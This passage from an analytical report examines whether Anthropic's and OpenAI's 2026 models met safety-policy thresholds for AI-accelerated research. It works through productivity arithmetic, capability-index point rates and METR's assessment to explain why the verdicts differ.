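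None of these is a rate of progress. To turn the code figure into one, an assessor first has to know how much of an engineer's time goes into writing code. Suppose it is 40 per cent, and that each line is still worth as much as before. If coding becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the same project takes

0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65

of the time it used to, so the engineer gets through about 1.5 times as much work. Even with instant coding the gain would be only 1.7 times, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as ever.

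A similar calculation applies to the 26 per cent of work that AI led. If supervising that work takes a tenth of the time that doing it would, people can finish the whole workload in about 77 per cent of the time (0.74 + 0.026), which raises output per person by about 30 per cent. The true gain is probably larger, because this calculation leaves out the work in which AI helped without leading, which was most of the rest.

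OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much an agent's day of work is worth compared with a person's. If the two are equal, total research labour is 4.1 times what people supply alone. If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, because agents repeat each other's work or pursue poor ideas, the total is only 1.3 times. The count also doesn't show whether agents are doing work that people would otherwise have done, or extra work that nobody would have thought worth a researcher's time.

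Estimates differ most on the next step, from researchers' output to overall progress. The table applies two assumptions to the gains Anthropic's staff reported during 2026. One is the exponent of 0.19 implied by the company's April estimate. The other is the square-root rule used earlier, which assumes that better methods supply half of progress and advance with the square root of productivity.

| Model in use | Reported productivity compared with no AI | Overall pace, exponent of 0.19 | Overall pace, square-root rule |
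|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Most capable internal model, autumn | 12 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The surveys differed in wording and in who took part, so the rise from 2 to 12 is only a rough guide. The conclusion depends more on which of the two rules is used. Under the square-root rule, Anthropic's rate of progress reached twice what it would have been without AI help at some point between June and the autumn. Under Anthropic's own April assumption, the rate was still well short of doubling, which would require staff to become about 40 times as productive.

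Nobody has measured the exponent that relates productivity to the speed of progress, and it may not be constant. With an exponent of 0.19, OpenAI's threshold of progress five times as fast would require more than 5,000 times the productivity. One rule seems unlikely to hold over so wide a range. Because computation often limits research, agents that chose better experiments would help more than agents that only ran the same experiments sooner.

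Input figures are more useful for dating the start of AI's influence. Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines a day from 2021 to 2024, and the number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. The 2024 acceleration on the ECI therefore came before any visible rise in coding output, at least at Anthropic. This further supports a late start for AI's influence, and so a threshold of about 30 points a year, though AI could have helped in ways that don't add lines of code.

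### OpenAI's models and the fivefold pace

OpenAI's threshold requires a much faster pace. GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra could have met its lagging indicator only if OpenAI's models had improved at a rate of about 57 ECI points a year for several months, based on the company's example of a new generation every four weeks.

The best public score from any developer rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, so OpenAI's released models gained at most that much. Six months at the required pace would have added 29 points, so these models cannot have met the indicator in this period if "several months" means six. Three months would have added 14 points, which is arithmetically possible only if they gained no more than 10 points in the other twelve months. The scores of OpenAI's unreleased models could change these conclusions.

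The agent-workdays figure doesn't suggest a fivefold pace either. Even if every agent-day were worth a full human day, 4.1 times the labour would make overall progress 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's implied exponent and 1.5 times under the square-root rule. OpenAI's definition also requires a comparison with 2024, which can't be made from its agents' share of present work.

### Why the verdicts differ

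Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence about the July models and disagreed about whether they had crossed the threshold. Part of the disagreement comes from the reference rate. The table shows this by comparing two recent rates with several possible reference rates. The recent rates are the 29 points a year METR found for Anthropic's models and the 19 points a year that the world's best models gained between August 2025 and November 2026.

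| Reference rate | Points a year | Anthropic's models, 29 points a year | World's best models, 19 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's best models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| METR's baseline for Anthropic, to October 2025 | 15 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Anthropic's index and Epoch's are not directly comparable, so the figures that mix them are rough. The middle and bottom rows are more informative because both reference rates describe Anthropic's models. One rate puts the company just above a doubling and the other just below, and both results fall well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An assessor could not settle the verdict by measuring more carefully whether the ratio is above or below two.

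Both paces are more than double that of the slower years before 2024, so someone who holds Anthropic to its February wording could reasonably conclude that its threshold has been crossed on speed alone. Only Anthropic's models come close to doubling the faster pace of the years after 2024. Someone looking at the whole industry would see a modest acceleration at most over those years, and could still accept everything METR found inside one company.

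The remaining disagreement is about causes and about what is being assessed. In April, Anthropic wrote that it cared about a model's own contribution to the pace of development, "not the aggregate pace of a lab that happens to use it". In November, a day after finding that its newest released model fell short of the threshold, Anthropic told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall progress and its expectations for future models. A company can meet the threshold even if a single released model does not, especially when its best models are internal, but Anthropic had declined in April to rely on the aggregate pace.
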